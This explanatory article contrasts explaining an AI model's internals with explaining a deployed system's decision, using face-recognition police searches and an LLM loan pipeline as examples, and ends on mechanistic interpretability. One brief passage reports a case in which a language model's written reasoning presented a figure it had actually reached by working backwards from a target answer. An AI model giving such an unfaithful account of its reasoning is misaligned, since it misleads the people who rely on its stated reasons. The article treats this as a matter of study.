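# Explaining an AI model and explaining a deployed system's decision

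## From a trained model to a decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of research that tries to explain to people what AI systems do. It includes two tasks that sound alike. The first is explaining a model, which means showing how a system such as a face-recognition network or a language model turns inputs into outputs. The second is explaining a decision that an AI system contributed to, such as why a bank refused a particular applicant or why the police suspected a particular man.

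A model is a trained network. It has an architecture, the fixed plan of its calculations, and weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the calculations give useful results. A deployed system is the model in use, together with everything else that shapes the outcome: the input data and the software that prepares it, the settings, the databases, other programs, any written instructions and the people who act on the result. The loan applicant and the suspect deal with the deployed system, never with the model alone.

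Two kinds of model are enough to show how the parts fit together. An embedding network turns an input, such as a photograph of a face, into a list of numbers, so that similar inputs get similar lists. A large language model (LLM) assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text.

### A face becomes 128 numbers

FaceNet, an embedding network from Google, is a good place to start, though it is old by the field's standards. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) published a full table of its layers, and later networks kept the same basic scheme.

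Before the network runs, a separate program, the face detector, finds the face in a photograph and crops the photograph tightly around it. The software then resizes the crop to 220 by 220 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network's input is a grid of 145,200 numbers.

The first layer is a convolution with 64 small filters, each a block of weights 7 pixels wide, 7 high and 3 colours deep. It slides every filter across the image two pixels at a time. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the filter's weights and adds the products, so a large total marks a spot where the image resembles the filter's pattern. The result is a 110 by 110 grid with 64 values at each point. The layer has only about 9,000 weights (7 × 7 × 3 × 64). Later convolutions do the same to the grids that earlier ones produce. Between convolutions, rectifiers replace negative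 values with zero, and pooling steps shrink the grid by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

After the last pooling step, the grid has 7 by 7 points with 256 values each, and every value depends on a wide area of the face. Three fully connected layers, in which each input value can affect each output value, reduce these 12,544 numbers to 128. A final step rescales the 128 numbers so that their squares add up to one, which makes them an arrow of length one in a space of 128 dimensions. This arrow is the face's embedding. The network has 140 million weights and performs about 1.6 billion arithmetic operations per face.

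Nobody wrote a rule about eyes or noses into those weights. They came from training on 100 to 200 million face images of about 8 million people, taken three at a time. Each triplet has an anchor (a photograph of some person), a positive (another photograph of the same person) and a negative (a photograph of somebody else). Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a quantity called the triplet loss:

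L = Σ [ ‖f(a) − f(p)‖² − ‖f(a) − f(n)‖² + α ]₊

Here f(a), f(p) and f(n) are the embeddings of the anchor, positive and negative, and the sum runs over the triplets. The double bars with the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between the matching entries of two embeddings. α is a margin, which Schroff and colleagues set at 0.2. The bracket with the plus sign turns any negative value inside it into zero.

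Suppose the anchor lies at a squared distance of 0.50 from the positive and 0.60 from the negative. The positive is closer, as it should be, but the gap is smaller than the margin of 0.20, so the loss is 0.50 − 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.10. Training therefore adjusts the weights slightly to pull the two photographs of the same person together and push the negative, a photograph of a stranger, away. If the positive stays at 0.50, the loss falls to zero once the negative reaches 0.70, and the triplet stops affecting the weights. Most triplets picked at random already have zero loss, so Schroff and colleagues searched each batch of roughly 1,800 images for negatives close to the anchor. Using the very closest could make the network collapse early in training to the same output for every face, so they preferred negatives slightly further from the anchor than the positive was.

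The loss only compares distances. It doesn't specify how close two faces must be before a system should treat them as one person, so someone has to choose that number after training. The number is a decision threshold, the cut-off that determines whether a score leads to an action.

For arrows of length one, squared distance and the angle between the arrows carry the same information. Multiplying out the square gives

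‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2u·v = 2 − 2cos θ

where θ is the angle between u and v. The scale runs from 0 for identical embeddings to 4 for opposite ones. Take two photographs whose embeddings have a cosine of 0.60. Their squared distance is 2 − 1.20 = 0.80. Schroff and colleagues illustrated their method with a set of faces in varied poses and lighting, for which a threshold of 1.1 would classify every pair correctly, and at that threshold the two photographs match. An operator worried about false matches might set the threshold at 0.7 instead, and then they do not match. The pixels, the weights and the embeddings are the same both times.

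There is also no single correct threshold. Schroff and colleagues ran ten rounds on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard public test, each time choosing the threshold from nine tenths of the data and testing it on the remaining tenth. The best value was 1.242 in nine rounds and 1.256 in the other, both noticeably higher than 1.1.

*50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (Kim, Jain and Liu, 2025) describes how researchers have moved since 2015 from triplets to losses that assign each person in the training data their own direction. The loss in ArcFace, the best known of these, measures the angle between a face's embedding and that person's direction and adds a fixed margin to the angle during training. The margin makes the task harder, so photographs of one person end up in a tighter cluster. Some newer networks have also replaced convolutions with the Transformer, the architecture behind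 LLMs. According to *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* (2026), almost every modern face-recognition model still maps a cropped face to a fixed-length vector, which software then compares with other vectors.

How the software uses the comparison depends on the task. *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems* (Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi, 2024) describes verification, in which the software compares two faces and declares a match if their cosine similarity exceeds the threshold. Phones do this when they unlock. In identification, such as a police search, the software compares one face with a whole gallery and ranks the gallery by similarity.

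The individual numbers in an embedding have no labels. Kim and colleagues point out that the network blends every visible cue, including scars, expression and age, into one vector, and that it is difficult to work out afterwards which cues contributed to a match.

### A text becomes a list of probabilities

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. The original version has an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. Most LLMs keep only the decoder, without its link to an encoder, and run it on a single text that the model keeps adding to.

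Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues used one vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English and German together. The model then looks up a learned vector for each token, which is 512 numbers long in their base version. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because attention alone does not account for word order.

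Attention is the step that moves information between positions. The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, a query, a key and a value. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token up to that point: it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. A high dot product means that the earlier token will count for a lot. For all tokens at once, the calculation is

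Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, and dₖ is the length of a key. Softmax turns any list of scores into positive shares that add up to one. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Dividing by √dₖ keeps the scores moderate, since long vectors tend to give large dot products, and very large scores would push nearly the whole share onto one token and make the model hard to train.

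For example, in a loan file, the query at the last position might have a dot product of 16 with the key for "arrears" and 8 with the key for "salary". Keys in the original model are 64 numbers long, so each dot product is divided by 8, the square root of 64, to give scores of 2 and 1. If those were the only two tokens, softmax would convert the scores to shares of 73% and 27%, and the result would be 73% of the value vector for "arrears" plus 27% of the one for "salary".

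The original model runs eight of these calculations in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices, and joins the results. The layer then passes each position separately through a small feed-forward network, which expands the 512 numbers to 2,048, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces the result to 512 numbers. Both the attention step and the feed-forward network add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it, so information from early layers can reach much later ones. Vaswani and colleagues stacked six such layers. Current LLMs have many more layers and much longer vectors, but the textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) presents scaled dot-product attention, multiple heads and these additive connections essentially as they were in 2017.

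After the last layer, one more learned matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. These probabilities are the model's output, and something outside the model has to use them to pick a token.

The part that picks is the sampler, a short piece of ordinary software with settings of its own. The most important setting is the temperature, T, by which the sampler divides every score before the softmax:

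pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i and pᵢ its probability. Suppose an LLM has read a loan application and its next token can only be "approve", with a score of 2.0, or "refuse", with a score of 1.8. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 55% and 45%. At a temperature of 0.1, the scores become 20 and 18, and the probabilities are 88% and 12%. The sampler picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Out of a thousand identical applications, the lender would refuse about 450 at the higher temperature and about 120 at the lower one. If the operator set the system to always pick the token with the highest score, the lender would refuse none.

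When an applicant gets a refusal at temperature 1, the weights explain why a refusal had a 45% chance, but the random draw determined that it was picked. The draw matters more in real outputs, which are usually longer than one word. The sampler adds each token it picks to the text, and the model reads the longer text to score the next token, so an early draw can change the rest of the answer.

### From a photograph to a suspect

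Police forces in England and Wales use face recognition after a crime to identify unknown people. They make more than 25,000 such searches a month, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*. The government guide *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) says that officers gather footage from street cameras, phones, doorbells or social media, and send a picture of the person, called the probe image, to a trained operator.

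A search can go wrong because of a poor probe image, whatever the network's design. Schroff and colleagues tested FaceNet on images of different sizes without changing its weights. It correctly matched 86.4% of same-person pairs at 65,536 pixels per image, but only 37.8% at 1,600 pixels, where the face is 40 pixels across.

Next the software has to find the face and line it up. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet was right 98.87% of the time with a fixed crop from the centre of each picture, and 99.63% of the time when a separate face detector aligned the face first. The detector, which is not part of the network, eliminated two thirds of the errors. Operators can also step in at this point. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), prepared for the UK Home Office, evaluated the Cognitec software that police use to search their national database. Users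 can mark the eyes by hand and run the search again, which the testers did for 28 images whose first results looked odd. The software had failed to find the eyes in some of these images, and a small face in the background had caused a false recognition in others.

The embedding network runs only at this point. The software compares the resulting embedding with the stored ones, which the industry calls templates. They come from custody photographs in the Police National Database, which holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to a 2026 briefing from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The search can return only people in this database, so it will miss a culprit whom the police have never photographed and may still return an innocent person who has an old custody photograph. The templates also have to come from a compatible version of the network. Schroff and colleagues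 needed a special training procedure to make a new network's embeddings comparable with those of its predecessor. Without such a procedure, an operator who upgrades the network has to recompute every template.

Two settings then turn the ranking into a list of candidates. One is the maximum length of the list, which the National Physical Laboratory assumed to be 200 for its tests. The other is the threshold, the minimum similarity score a face needs to be listed (FaceNet uses distances instead, where lower means more alike). Without a threshold, the system returns the most similar faces however weak the resemblance, so a search for somebody who is not in the database still produces a full list of wrong names. NIST (2021), the US standards institute, distinguishes searches without a threshold, which it calls "investigation", from searches with one, which it calls "identification".

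The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people whose photos were among about 180,000 reference images and 3,914 for people whose photos were not. With no threshold, the top candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. With a threshold, the results per thousand searches were as follows.

| Threshold | Person in the database: searches that returned the right face | Person not in the database: searches that returned a wrong face |
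|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 919 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 974 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 990 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 995 | 131 |
| 0.70 | 998 | 326 |

Every row describes the same algorithm. Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 finds eight more of every thousand people who are in the database, but makes a wrong candidate twelve times as likely for people who are not. These figures do not carry over directly to police work, because the test images were mostly good and the real database is about 90 times larger. National Physical Laboratory staff noted that the threshold may need tuning to the quality of the images being searched. Police forces still face the trade-off. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes documents showing that a higher threshold cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, and that the change lasted only until the following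 month.

The operator then looks through the candidates and decides whether any of them is the person in the probe image. If so, the name goes to an investigating officer, who makes further checks and weighs the other evidence before deciding whether to make an arrest. When a man complained to Thames Valley Police about an arrest that began with such a search, the force relied on this human review in its reply, saying that officers had made their own assessment of the images.

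A full answer to "why him?" may therefore have to mention the camera, the crop, the eye positions marked by hand, the old custody photograph, the version of the network, the length of the list, the threshold, and the judgements of the operator and the officer. The 140 million weights of a network like FaceNet would account for only one of these factors.

### From an application to a refusal

A lender that uses an LLM needs a similar chain with different parts. In an invented but ordinary example, an applicant fills in a web form and uploads three months of bank statements. A text-recognition program extracts the monthly income from the statements. Another program fetches the applicant's record from a credit bureau, a company that keeps files on people's debts and repayments. A template then assembles the prompt, the full text given to the model. The prompt contains the lender's instructions,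 an extract from its credit policy, the applicant's details and a request to answer "approve" or "refuse" with a short reason.

The LLM assigns probabilities to tokens, and the sampler picks among them. A parser then searches the resulting text for one of the two permitted words and converts it into a code. Fixed rules can override this code, for instance by refusing anyone whose existing debts exceed a set share of their income. A member of staff reviews the file in doubtful cases. Finally, the system fills in a letter and sends it.

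The same letter could go out for quite different reasons:

- The text-recognition program read an income of 2,800 as 2,300, and the LLM responded sensibly to a false figure.
- The credit bureau had mixed up two people with the same name.
- Somebody at the lender had reworded the instructions the week before, and "refuse" became the likelier answer for people with irregular earnings.
- "Approve" was ahead by 55% to 45%, and the sampler drew "refuse".
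- The LLM's answer favoured approval but used neither permitted word, and the parser treats anything it cannot read as a refusal.
- The LLM approved the loan and the debt rule overrode it.

Some of these causes are faults, and others are the lender's policy working as intended. An applicant who wants to challenge the refusal needs to know which one applies, since correcting a misread bank statement won't help if a debt rule caused the refusal. In the last case, the LLM played no part in the refusal. The applicant also can't rely on the short reason the LLM wrote, because it was generated before the parser and the debt rule ran, without any information about what they did.

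### Four things to explain

"Explain the AI" can refer to any of four objects in these examples. Examining them in order shows how much each one leaves open.

| What needs explaining | In the face search | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| The architecture | How convolutions, pooling and fully connected layers lead from pixels to a vector | How attention and feed-forward layers lead from tokens to scores |
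| The trained weights | What patterns the filters respond to after training, and how later layers combine them | What the learned matrices have come to compute, for example about arrears or income |
| One output | Why this probe image has this embedding | Why this prompt gives "refuse" a probability of 45% |
| One decision of the deployed system | Why this man became a candidate, and then a suspect | Why this applicant received a refusal |

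The same architecture can have many sets of weights. Schroff and colleagues trained one of their smaller designs on 2.6 million images and again on 260 million, for 700 hours each time. The share of same-person pairs that it recognized as matches rose from 76.3% to 86.2%. A diagram of the layers could not explain the difference, because it would be identical for both networks.

An individual output depends on the input as well as the weights. FaceNet's results on small and large pictures came from the same weights. A researcher who knows what a filter generally responds to may still have to examine a particular photograph to find out why its embedding is close to a different person's. Sometimes the explanation is that the two people look alike. The National Physical Laboratory's test group included identical twins, and comparisons between them scored as high as comparisons between two pictures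 of one person usually do.

A model's output also does not determine the decision. One operator can count the pair of photographs with a squared distance of 0.80 as a match, while another counts it as a mismatch. A 45% probability of "refuse" can lead to either a refusal letter or an approval letter.

From here on, model-level interpretability means understanding how a model's architecture and learned weights turn inputs into outputs, which covers the first three rows of the table. Operational explainability means being able to say what led the deployed system to make a particular real decision. It covers the last row, and may or may not require an account of the other three. These terms need defining because researchers use "interpretability" and "explainability" in different and sometimes conflicting ways.

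Operational explainability does not depend on whether the decision is good. *Four Principles of Explainable AI as Applied to Biometrics* (Phillips and Przybocki, 2020) requires an accurate explanation to describe how the system reached its conclusion, including how it went wrong if the conclusion was wrong. Even when the answer is correct, a reasonable-sounding explanation of it can be false. In the paper's example, a system correctly identifies a car, and the explanation given is that the object has four wheels and is the right size, when the system actually relied on the object's likeness to a car in the training data.

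They also describe a bank that lets customers into their accounts by voice. The system compares the caller's voice with a stored sample and returns true or false. A false result may mean that the voices did not match well enough, that the caller had made too many attempts, that the account was locked or that the system could not connect to its server. If a failed connection shut the customer out, a complete operational explanation needs only one sentence about the server and nothing about how the voice model works.

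## Why the two questions are confused

A customer locked out by a bank's voice system and an engineer who maintains the voice model may both ask why the system refused access, but they need different answers. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) illustrates this with the question "Why is that car red?" In a physics class, a good answer mentions the wavelengths of light the paint reflects. Police officers looking for a blue car with the same number plate want to know whether somebody repainted it. "Why did the AI refuse?" is ambiguous in the same way, and the field's vocabulary makes the ambiguity hard to notice.

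### One pair of words, several meanings

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, asked people who work with language technology what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. They contacted 94 specialists, 14 of whom agreed to take part, and a referral added a fifteenth. About two thirds of the interviewees came from companies and the rest from universities. The interviews ran from December 2023 to September 2024. Every interviewee got the same questions, and the team coded the transcripts for recurring themes.

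Ten of the 15 defined explainability as giving the reasons for a model's output, regardless of what happens inside the model. Ten, not necessarily the same people, defined interpretability as understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of the output. Yet seven said the two words were interchangeable. Only eight distinguished between them, so at least two of the people who defined explainability in terms of outputs would also have called it "interpretability".

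University researchers varied more in their usage than company staff did. Fifteen people, some of whom the team already knew, can't show how common each usage is, but they do show that specialists disagree. Dhaini and colleagues found no consensus in the published literature either. Some papers treat the words as synonyms, and those that separate them disagree about how they differ. The disagreement has continued. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, describes three groups of researchers: one holds that interpretable models are explainable by default, another holds the reverse, and a third uses the words interchangeably.

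Official guidance doesn't settle the terminology. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation" and interpretability as the meaning of a system's output in the context of its purpose. NIST says explainability can answer "how" a decision was made and interpretability can answer "why". *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the Vector Institute in Toronto, reverses the terms, using "interpretability" for how the model functions internally and "explainability" for why it made a particular decision.

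A lender's contract with a software supplier might require an "explainable" model. A supplier who follows NIST could deliver a description of how the model works, while one who follows the Vector Institute could deliver reasons for individual refusals. Each could reasonably claim to have met the contract. European data-protection law refers to the "logic involved" in an automated decision, which lawyers can also read either way.

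Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, use the words in yet another way. They argue that neural networks are already explainable. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms by breast tissue density. A full explanation of one result would list every weight, the architecture, the numbers that make up the image and the rule that picks the most probable category, from which the result can be deduced. Hardly anyone could understand such a list, but they hold that an explanation is still an explanation when its complexity makes it hard to follow. They use "interpretation" for what a person does to make an explanation more understandable, for instance by narrowing it to a single patient or replacing it with a simpler approximation.

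Other philosophers object that an explanation nobody understands explains nothing. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* takes a similar view, that the same reason can be an explanation for one person and not for another. Erasmus and colleagues reply that understanding depends partly on the listener, since an engineer may follow what a radiologist cannot, so it is a poor test of whether an explanation exists. Their position clearly separates the two issues, but a patient would get no practical benefit from being told that her result is explainable in this sense.

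| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| Most interviewees of Dhaini and colleagues | Understanding the model's inner workings | Giving reasons for an output |
| NIST | What an output means, given the system's purpose | How the system's mechanisms work |
| Ramachandram and colleagues | How the model functions internally | Why the model made a particular decision |
| Erasmus and colleagues | Being able to make an explanation more understandable | Having an explanation, however complex |

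### What "black box" refers to

When people call a lender's AI a black box, they may mean that nobody can follow the model's calculations, or that the lender won't disclose them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term in both senses, for a function too complicated for any human to comprehend or a proprietary one.

Jenna Burrell's 2016 article on opacity, summarized in Rost's *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), draws a finer distinction between three forms of opacity. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states. The second is technical illiteracy, the gap between people who can write code and people who can't. The third comes from machine learning itself, because algorithms that learn from data at a large scale don't work the way people reason. The blogger behind Philosophical Disquisitions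 (2016) found the article useful and admitted to having conflated all three.

Burrell separated these kinds of opacity because they need different remedies. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests that legislators could reduce secrecy by pushing decision-makers towards open-source systems, though companies and governments have an interest in resisting. Open code doesn't help a loan applicant who can't read it, and an expert who can may still not understand what 140 million weights compute. Opacity therefore depends on the person as well as the system, as *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) stresses. A system that is understandable in principle can still be opaque to its users.

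COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, shows how hard it can be to tell secrecy from complexity. Rost describes it as a statistical model that any trained reviewer could assess if its owner did not protect it as a trade secret. Rudin considers it overly complicated because it needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Outsiders can't tell which description is right while the formula remains secret. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method, but it let judges keep using COMPAS. It required written warnings and ruled that the score must not determine a sentence.

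Rudin also reports that typing errors are common in COMPAS questionnaires and have sometimes determined who got bail. If each of 130 entries had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of questionnaires (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) would contain at least one error. To find out that a clerk had mistyped an entry, a defendant would need the completed questionnaire, not just the published formula. Burrell's account of opacity allows for this problem because it starts from the person who receives the result. In a passage that *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* quotes, she observes that this person rarely knows how or why an algorithm reached a classification, and that the inputs "may be entirely unknown or known only partially".

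Even when a model is too complex to follow, some kinds of explanation may still be possible. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from after-the-fact explanation, which conveys something useful about a result without necessarily revealing the mechanism. In the strictest sense, a model is transparent if a person could work through its whole calculation in a reasonable time. FaceNet fails this test because its 1.6 billion operations for a single face would take a person about 50 years at one operation per second. Lipton points out that a long enough list of simple rules can fail this test too.

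Less demanding kinds of transparency require that people understand what each input, weight and step means, or that they understand the training procedure well enough to guarantee that it settles on a single solution. After-the-fact explanation requires neither. A diagnostic program might support its conclusion by showing a doctor similar past cases. People also explain themselves after the fact. A loan officer can give reasons for a refusal even though nobody can inspect the calculations in the officer's brain. Those reasons may be wrong. Lipton left open how anyone could prove that an explanation given to an affected person was correct "and not merely appeasing".

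Lipton also suggests why people expect so much from model-level interpretability. They usually ask for it when good test scores don't reassure them about how a model will behave in use, for example because the scores don't measure fairness or because conditions have changed since training. Their worry is about deployment, but the methods researchers offer mostly examine the model.

### Local explanations stop at the model

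Global and local explanations are both explanations of a model. Ramachandram and colleagues describe global explanations as accounts of a model's overall behaviour and local explanations as accounts of individual predictions. This standard distinction can be mistaken for the one between explaining a model and explaining a real decision.

Erasmus and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. An explanation that covers every input uses the function h(x) = |x|, while one that covers only positive inputs can use the simpler f(x) = x. The second explanation is local relative to the first because it accounts for only some of the same outputs. It is easier to understand, but it describes the same network and takes the input as given.

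Machine-learning papers often call a model's output its "decision", which hides the difference between a prediction and what somebody does with it. In the loan example, if the LLM favoured approval but the debt rule overrode it, a local explanation would explain an approval that the applicant never received. The text-recognition program might also have misread an income of 2,800 as 2,300. A local explanation could then correctly identify low income as the main reason the LLM gave "refuse" a high probability. An applicant who sees the figure may spot the mistake, but one who sees only "low income" will probably conclude that they earn too little.

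Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, use an imaginary accident to illustrate the missing causes. Debris on its camera makes a self-driving car misread a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. The car speeds up, hits a bump that it could not detect, leaves the road and crashes into a wall. The bump did not affect how the software read the sign, but the car would not have crashed without it. Jacovi and colleagues compared a wide variety of explanation methods with a complete account of this kind and found that every method left out at least one type of cause. They warn that people may fill such gaps with wrong guesses, often by imagining how a human would have acted.

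An explanation of either the model or the deployed system can therefore cover one case or many. The face search has examples of all four combinations.

| | Many cases | One case |
|---|---|---|
| The model | How the network turns faces into embeddings | Why two people's photographs have similar embeddings |
| The deployed system | How often searches return a wrong face at a given threshold | Why a particular man became a suspect |

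The usual division between global and local explanations covers only the top row. The National Physical Laboratory's results for different thresholds belong in the bottom row because they describe how a whole search system behaves across thousands of searches. The laboratory's staff could measure this without interpreting the model's weights.

### "Nobody understands the model, so nobody can explain the decision"

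This confusion leads to two bad arguments. One is that if we don't understand the model, we can't understand the decision. Debevoise's *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a law firm's guidance on generative AI, describes it as a common objection: nobody really knows how LLMs arrive at their answers, so organizations should not use them to decide who gets a job interview, a mortgage or a university place.

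Debevoise divides explainability into five kinds. Process explainability covers the steps taken and the roles of people and AI in them. Design explainability covers the model's purpose, training and main features, and data explainability covers the data used to train and operate it. Model explainability requires knowing which internal mechanisms produced an output, while rationale explainability requires knowing only the main factors behind it. A lender that refuses a mortgage can describe the process and the data and give the main reasons, such as a low credit score or high debts, without showing exactly how all the factors combined.

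The objection fails whenever the cause of the decision lies outside the model. If a log shows that the LLM approved a loan and the debt rule then overrode the approval, the log is enough to explain the refusal, even if nobody understands any of the LLM's weights.

Debevoise's answer is weaker when the LLM did determine the outcome. If every other part of the lender's system worked correctly and the LLM gave "refuse" a probability of 95%, the records would show that the LLM's answer led to the refusal, but not which facts in the application made that answer so likely. Debevoise defines rationale explainability in terms of which factors the model weighed most heavily, which is a fact about the model. The firm also warns that if a user asks an LLM for its reasons, the answer "almost certainly won't be accurate". Yet in discussing a tool that scores job applicants' résumés, the firm supposes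 that the machine can name the two most important factors.

The firm adds that loan officers and hiring committees can't fully account for their judgements either. This is a fair argument against demanding a complete account of an LLM's calculations, but it gives no reason to believe that the factors an LLM names affected its decision. Somebody still has to check whether they did, either by studying the model or by changing those factors and testing how it responds.

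### "The model is open, so its decisions are transparent"

The opposite argument is that access to a model is enough to understand its decisions. Rost comes close to this when he classes COMPAS as a case where forced disclosure is enough to restore oversight, though he also wants defendants to have rights to contest the tool's use. The firm Debevoise comes close when it reasons that reviewers of conventional software can trace exactly how each input led to an output because they can inspect every branch of the program.

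Both discuss systems much simpler than LLMs, and the argument has a gap even there. Suppose a program has one published rule, which refuses anyone with an income below 2,500. A reviewer can fully trace an applicant's refusal to a recorded income of 2,300. But the trace doesn't show that the applicant actually earns 2,800, because the income was recorded incorrectly before the rule ran.

The reviewer may not understand a neural network's trace either. Sheh and Monteath (2018) note in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that anyone with access to a network can print all its weights and activations, the intermediate values it computes for an input. They write that for all but the most trivial problems, the printout is neither understandable nor efficient enough to be useful. Zhong likewise treats a recipient's understanding as something to test, because a person can see information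 about a model without understanding it.

Debevoise blames a different feature of LLMs, saying that their outputs are probabilistic and "therefore defy step by step tracing". This confuses the model with the sampler, which introduces the randomness. An operator can record the sampler's choices or turn off random sampling. A reviewer could then trace the calculation step by step, but would still have to work out what the steps mean, which is harder.

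Published weights also omit most of what distinguishes one lender from another. Two lenders could download the same open model, write different prompts and debt rules, and give the same applicant opposite answers. Open weights let outside researchers study the model's internals and run their own tests without the developer's permission. But to reconstruct one refusal, they would also need the exact prompt, the sampler's settings and a record of what the lender's other software and staff did with the answer.

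## The view that the model's internal computation explains its decisions

When a lender's records rule out every cause of a refusal outside the LLM, the cause must lie inside it. Many interpretability researchers conclude that an explanation of the refusal has to describe the LLM's internal computation. A loan officer might read the file and attribute the refusal to the applicant's low income, but this plausible explanation would be wrong if the computation actually depended on her postcode.

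Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made this case to a general audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025). When an LLM summarizes a financial document, he wrote, its developers can't say precisely why it produced one word rather than another, or why it sometimes makes a mistake on a task it usually gets right. He gave mortgage assessment as an example of work where opaque models are hard to use because the law requires explanations. He said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

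Asking the LLM for its reasons doesn't solve the problem. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning included a figure it had reached by working backwards from a target answer.

### What counts as explaining a model

Mechanistic interpretability is research that seeks the causal steps inside a trained network and tests them by intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give it a stricter definition with four conditions:

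- **Model-level:** the explanation concerns the network alone, without the sampler or other software around it.
- **Ontic:** it refers to things that really exist in the network, and not to convenient fictions that help people predict its behaviour.
- **Causal-mechanistic:** it follows the process from input to output without gaps. A correlation between postcodes and refusals would not qualify.
- **Falsifiable:** an experiment could show it to be wrong.

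They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what it explains. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the explanation's intermediate results to match the network's intermediate values, layer by layer.

Suppose a network refuses anyone whose debts exceed 40% of their income. It could divide debts by income and compare the result with 0.4, or multiply income by 0.4 and compare the result with the debts. For an applicant who earns 2,000 and owes 900, dividing gives 0.45 and multiplying gives 800, so both methods lead to a refusal. An explanation that describes the wrong method would pass every test on ordinary applicants. It could fail for somebody with no income, since a network that divides would have to divide by zero.

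Researchers can know a network's architecture and weights without knowing which method it uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain why using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis. The computational level concerns what a system is working out and why, such as whether an applicant can repay. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes and how it represents the information. The implementation level concerns how hardware carries out those steps, which for a neural network means multiplying matrices on chips. Researchers know practically everything about the implementation, but they don't know the algorithm. They can read every weight, repeat any run exactly and change any value along the way. But the attention formula is the same for "arrears" as for "salary", so they can't tell from it whether a model compares debts with income.

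The programme assumes that people could understand the algorithm if they found it. A network might rely on concepts that have no human equivalent, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that this is not a serious obstacle. In the strong form, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of such a system, given enough time and good tools. In the weak form, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, but they think researchers should consider changing course if somebody disproves the weak form. If an LLM sorted loan applicants by a pattern that no human concept fits, there could be a faithful explanation of a refusal that no loan officer could use.

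### How an attribution graph works

The algorithm is hard to find by looking at individual neurons, the intermediate numbers inside a feed-forward network, because a single neuron often responds to several things that seem unrelated. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

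Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get round this by studying a substitute. They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward networks. Its units are called features, and it works as follows:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) x(ℓ) )

ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ D(k→ℓ) a(k), for all layers k up to ℓ

Here x(ℓ) is the vector that the model passes to layer ℓ, and E and D are learned matrices. The vector a(ℓ) lists how active each feature is, and most of its entries are zero because JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. The vector ŷ(ℓ) is the transcoder's estimate of the original feed-forward network's output. Training reduces the sum of this estimate's squared error and a penalty for active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features to roughly a hundred per token, and many of them correspond to something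 recognizable, such as a place or a grammatical role.

Replacing the feed-forward networks with the transcoder gives the replacement model, an imperfect copy of the original. For a small 18-layer model, the best version had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. Researchers therefore correct the copy for each prompt they study, adding an error term wherever its values differ from the original's and keeping the attention shares fixed at their values from the original run. The corrected copy reproduces the original's output exactly, but only for that prompt, and nobody can interpret the error terms.

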